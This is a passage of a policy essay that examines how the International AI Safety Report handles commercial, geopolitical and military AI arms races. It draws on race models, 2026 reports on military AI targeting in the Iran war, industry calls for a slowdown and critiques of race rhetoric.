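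The result on information suggests that more openness isn't always safer. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their public models on shared tests, though not the models they keep to themselves. But Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't show that secrecy is best overall, and they note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. Their result is also about knowledge of capabilities. Publishing safety test results would give competitors a different kind of information, and might reassure them that they could be careful too without falling behind.

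Proposed remedies for AI arms races include building trust between countries, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Merging teams would leave fewer competitors, but fewer groups would then control the leading models.

In this model, the teams never attack each other, and racing does harm only by making an AI disaster more likely. The model therefore supports the International AI Safety Report's decision to treat competition as a risk factor, but only for races in which the rivals can't go to war.

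### Companies, governments and armies

The word "race" covers at least three situations. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers and investors, and the main danger is that they test too little. A government can reduce this danger by making every company in its market follow the same rules, because a company loses less by being careful if its competitors must be careful too.

In a geopolitical race, governments compete for economic and strategic advantage, and no legislature can bind them all. A government may also relax its rules to help its own companies, so a geopolitical race can worsen a commercial one. Countries could negotiate common rules, but Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination can take a long time and limits each country's freedom to experiment.

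In a military race, countries compete on weapons and the speed of decisions in battle. The distinctive danger is that they may become more willing to fight, which is the main concern of Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argue that autonomous weapons make small conflicts between equally strong countries more likely, and that these can grow into large ones. When one side is much stronger, its government could start a war of aggression with less opposition at home, presumably because fewer of its own soldiers would die.

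Neither effect requires superhuman AI or a malfunctioning weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore think the danger is more immediate than the risks of superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions about how the technology will develop. They also fear that an arms race could lead governments to restrict AI research on national security grounds, which would make it harder for scientists to exchange ideas.

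*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the military AI arms race a separate heading. It makes a similar point about governments that can attack without endangering their soldiers, and describes Israel's use of an AI-guided drone swarm in May 2021 as the first in combat. But several of the dangers it lists, such as accidental use, loss of control and weapons falling into the wrong hands, would fit under the International AI Safety Report's existing headings. The strongest reason to treat a race as a separate risk is that it affects whether countries go to war.

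### Military AI and the report's scope

The International AI Safety Report has never had a section on military AI. In the introduction to the 2024 edition, Bengio mentioned military uses among the applications of narrow AI, which the report excludes, and said that other forums dealt with them. He added that lethal autonomous weapons were only a very small part of what armies do with AI. He cited the paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues for this remark, and it is the first entry in the edition's reference list, but he didn't mention its warning about an arms race. Shayne Longpre, one of the paper's four authors, was in the writing group for both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

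The 2025 introduction repeated the exclusion and cited the same paper. The 2026 introduction doesn't repeat it, but no heading in that edition covers military AI. The section on cyberattacks probably comes closest, since it reports that state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI.

Governments also discuss military AI in other forums. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), these discussions used to focus mainly on autonomous weapons, but since 2023 governments have paid more attention to wider military uses, including in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military AI. These forums are mainly for diplomatic negotiation, so they are a poor substitute for a scientific review. The UN's scientific panel can't provide one either, because its remit excludes military AI.

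The exclusion was easier to defend when armies used mostly narrow AI, such as systems that only recognise tanks in photographs. Those systems fall outside the report's scope, but a language model that summarises intelligence for officers falls within it, at least by the report's definition of general-purpose AI.

### Evidence from 2026

This problem became much more concrete when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, a few weeks after the latest edition came out. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not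 released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

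The war shows that general-purpose AI may now be part of decisions about whom to attack, and that such systems can help an army choose targets faster than people could carefully check them. None of this shows that an arms race caused the strike. Iran was not a serious competitor in AI, and an army can rely too much on a machine even without pressure from a rival.

New evidence on the commercial race also comes from its participants, many of whom have asked for help to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier,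 Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This is roughly what one would expect if the companies were in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues describe. Each would prefer everyone to be more careful, but none wants to be careful alone, so they ask for a rule that binds them all. Their calls for such a rule have not stopped the competition. In November, Musk predicted that the next Grok model would overtake one of Anthropic's best within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026).

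*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them. A rule that delays everyone could help whichever company is ahead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are sincere, because either way they would ask for a law and keep building in the meantime.

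Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together might find it hard, because competition law exists to stop them from agreeing to compete less, even when safety requires it. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

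### The danger of talking about a race

Some researchers think that talk of a race is itself part of the danger. One is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Politicians who believe they are in a race have less patience for careful debate about safety, and their speeches may persuade another country to start racing. A real race could then make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners.

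Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which is about the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. The paper questions whether China's government was pursuing that goal in the way the claim assumes, and warns that belief in a race could start one. American companies have also used the supposed race to argue against regulation.

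This criticism doesn't apply to every kind of race. Companies do compete, and they would continue to even if everyone stopped calling it a race. The criticism is strongest against claims about a foreign government's intentions, which outsiders find hard to check. The success of Chinese models in 2026 doesn't settle whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because a country can build excellent AI for its factories and hospitals without that goal. But a government that wrongly assumed its rival was not racing could also suffer serious harm, so the sensible response is to look for better evidence about the rival.

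A report from more than a hundred experts, with advisers nominated by both Western governments and China, would be a good place to collect that evidence. It could separate what countries are known to be building from what their rivals say about them. The 2026 edition's short passage on states comes close to this when it says governments may avoid safety measures if they "perceive" that other countries aren't adopting them, but it doesn't discuss whether such perceptions are accurate.

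### Whether competition is in the right place

The International AI Safety Report is mostly right not to give commercial races a separate section. A company that skips a test does harm only if something then goes wrong, and the edition already covers the main failures, from bad medical advice to help with biological weapons. A separate section would count many of these harms twice. Competition affects nearly all of them, so it makes sense to discuss it in the chapter on managing risks in general.

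The report makes no policy recommendations, and it could describe an arms race without making any. It already describes cyberattacks without telling governments how to respond, and the 2026 edition sets out some costs and benefits of international coordination without recommending a treaty. Bengio and colleagues could also say that a section on arms races would push them towards foreign policy, but these examples make that a weaker defence.

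The report's current placement of AI arms races is hardest to justify for military races, where fear of a rival can lead to war even if every system works. Market failure doesn't explain this danger, and the argument for leaving it to other forums is weaker now that armies may be using general-purpose models. Military races still don't meet the 2026 edition's deployment test for systemic risks, but the report could cover them in a separate section elsewhere in the chapter on risks.

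The edition could also say more about commercial races without changing how it labels them. Researchers could record how many days companies spend testing each model before release, and check whether that time shrinks after a competitor announces a better model. That would begin to fill the gap Bengio pointed out in 2025, when the case for a race to the bottom rested on economic theory and evidence from other industries.
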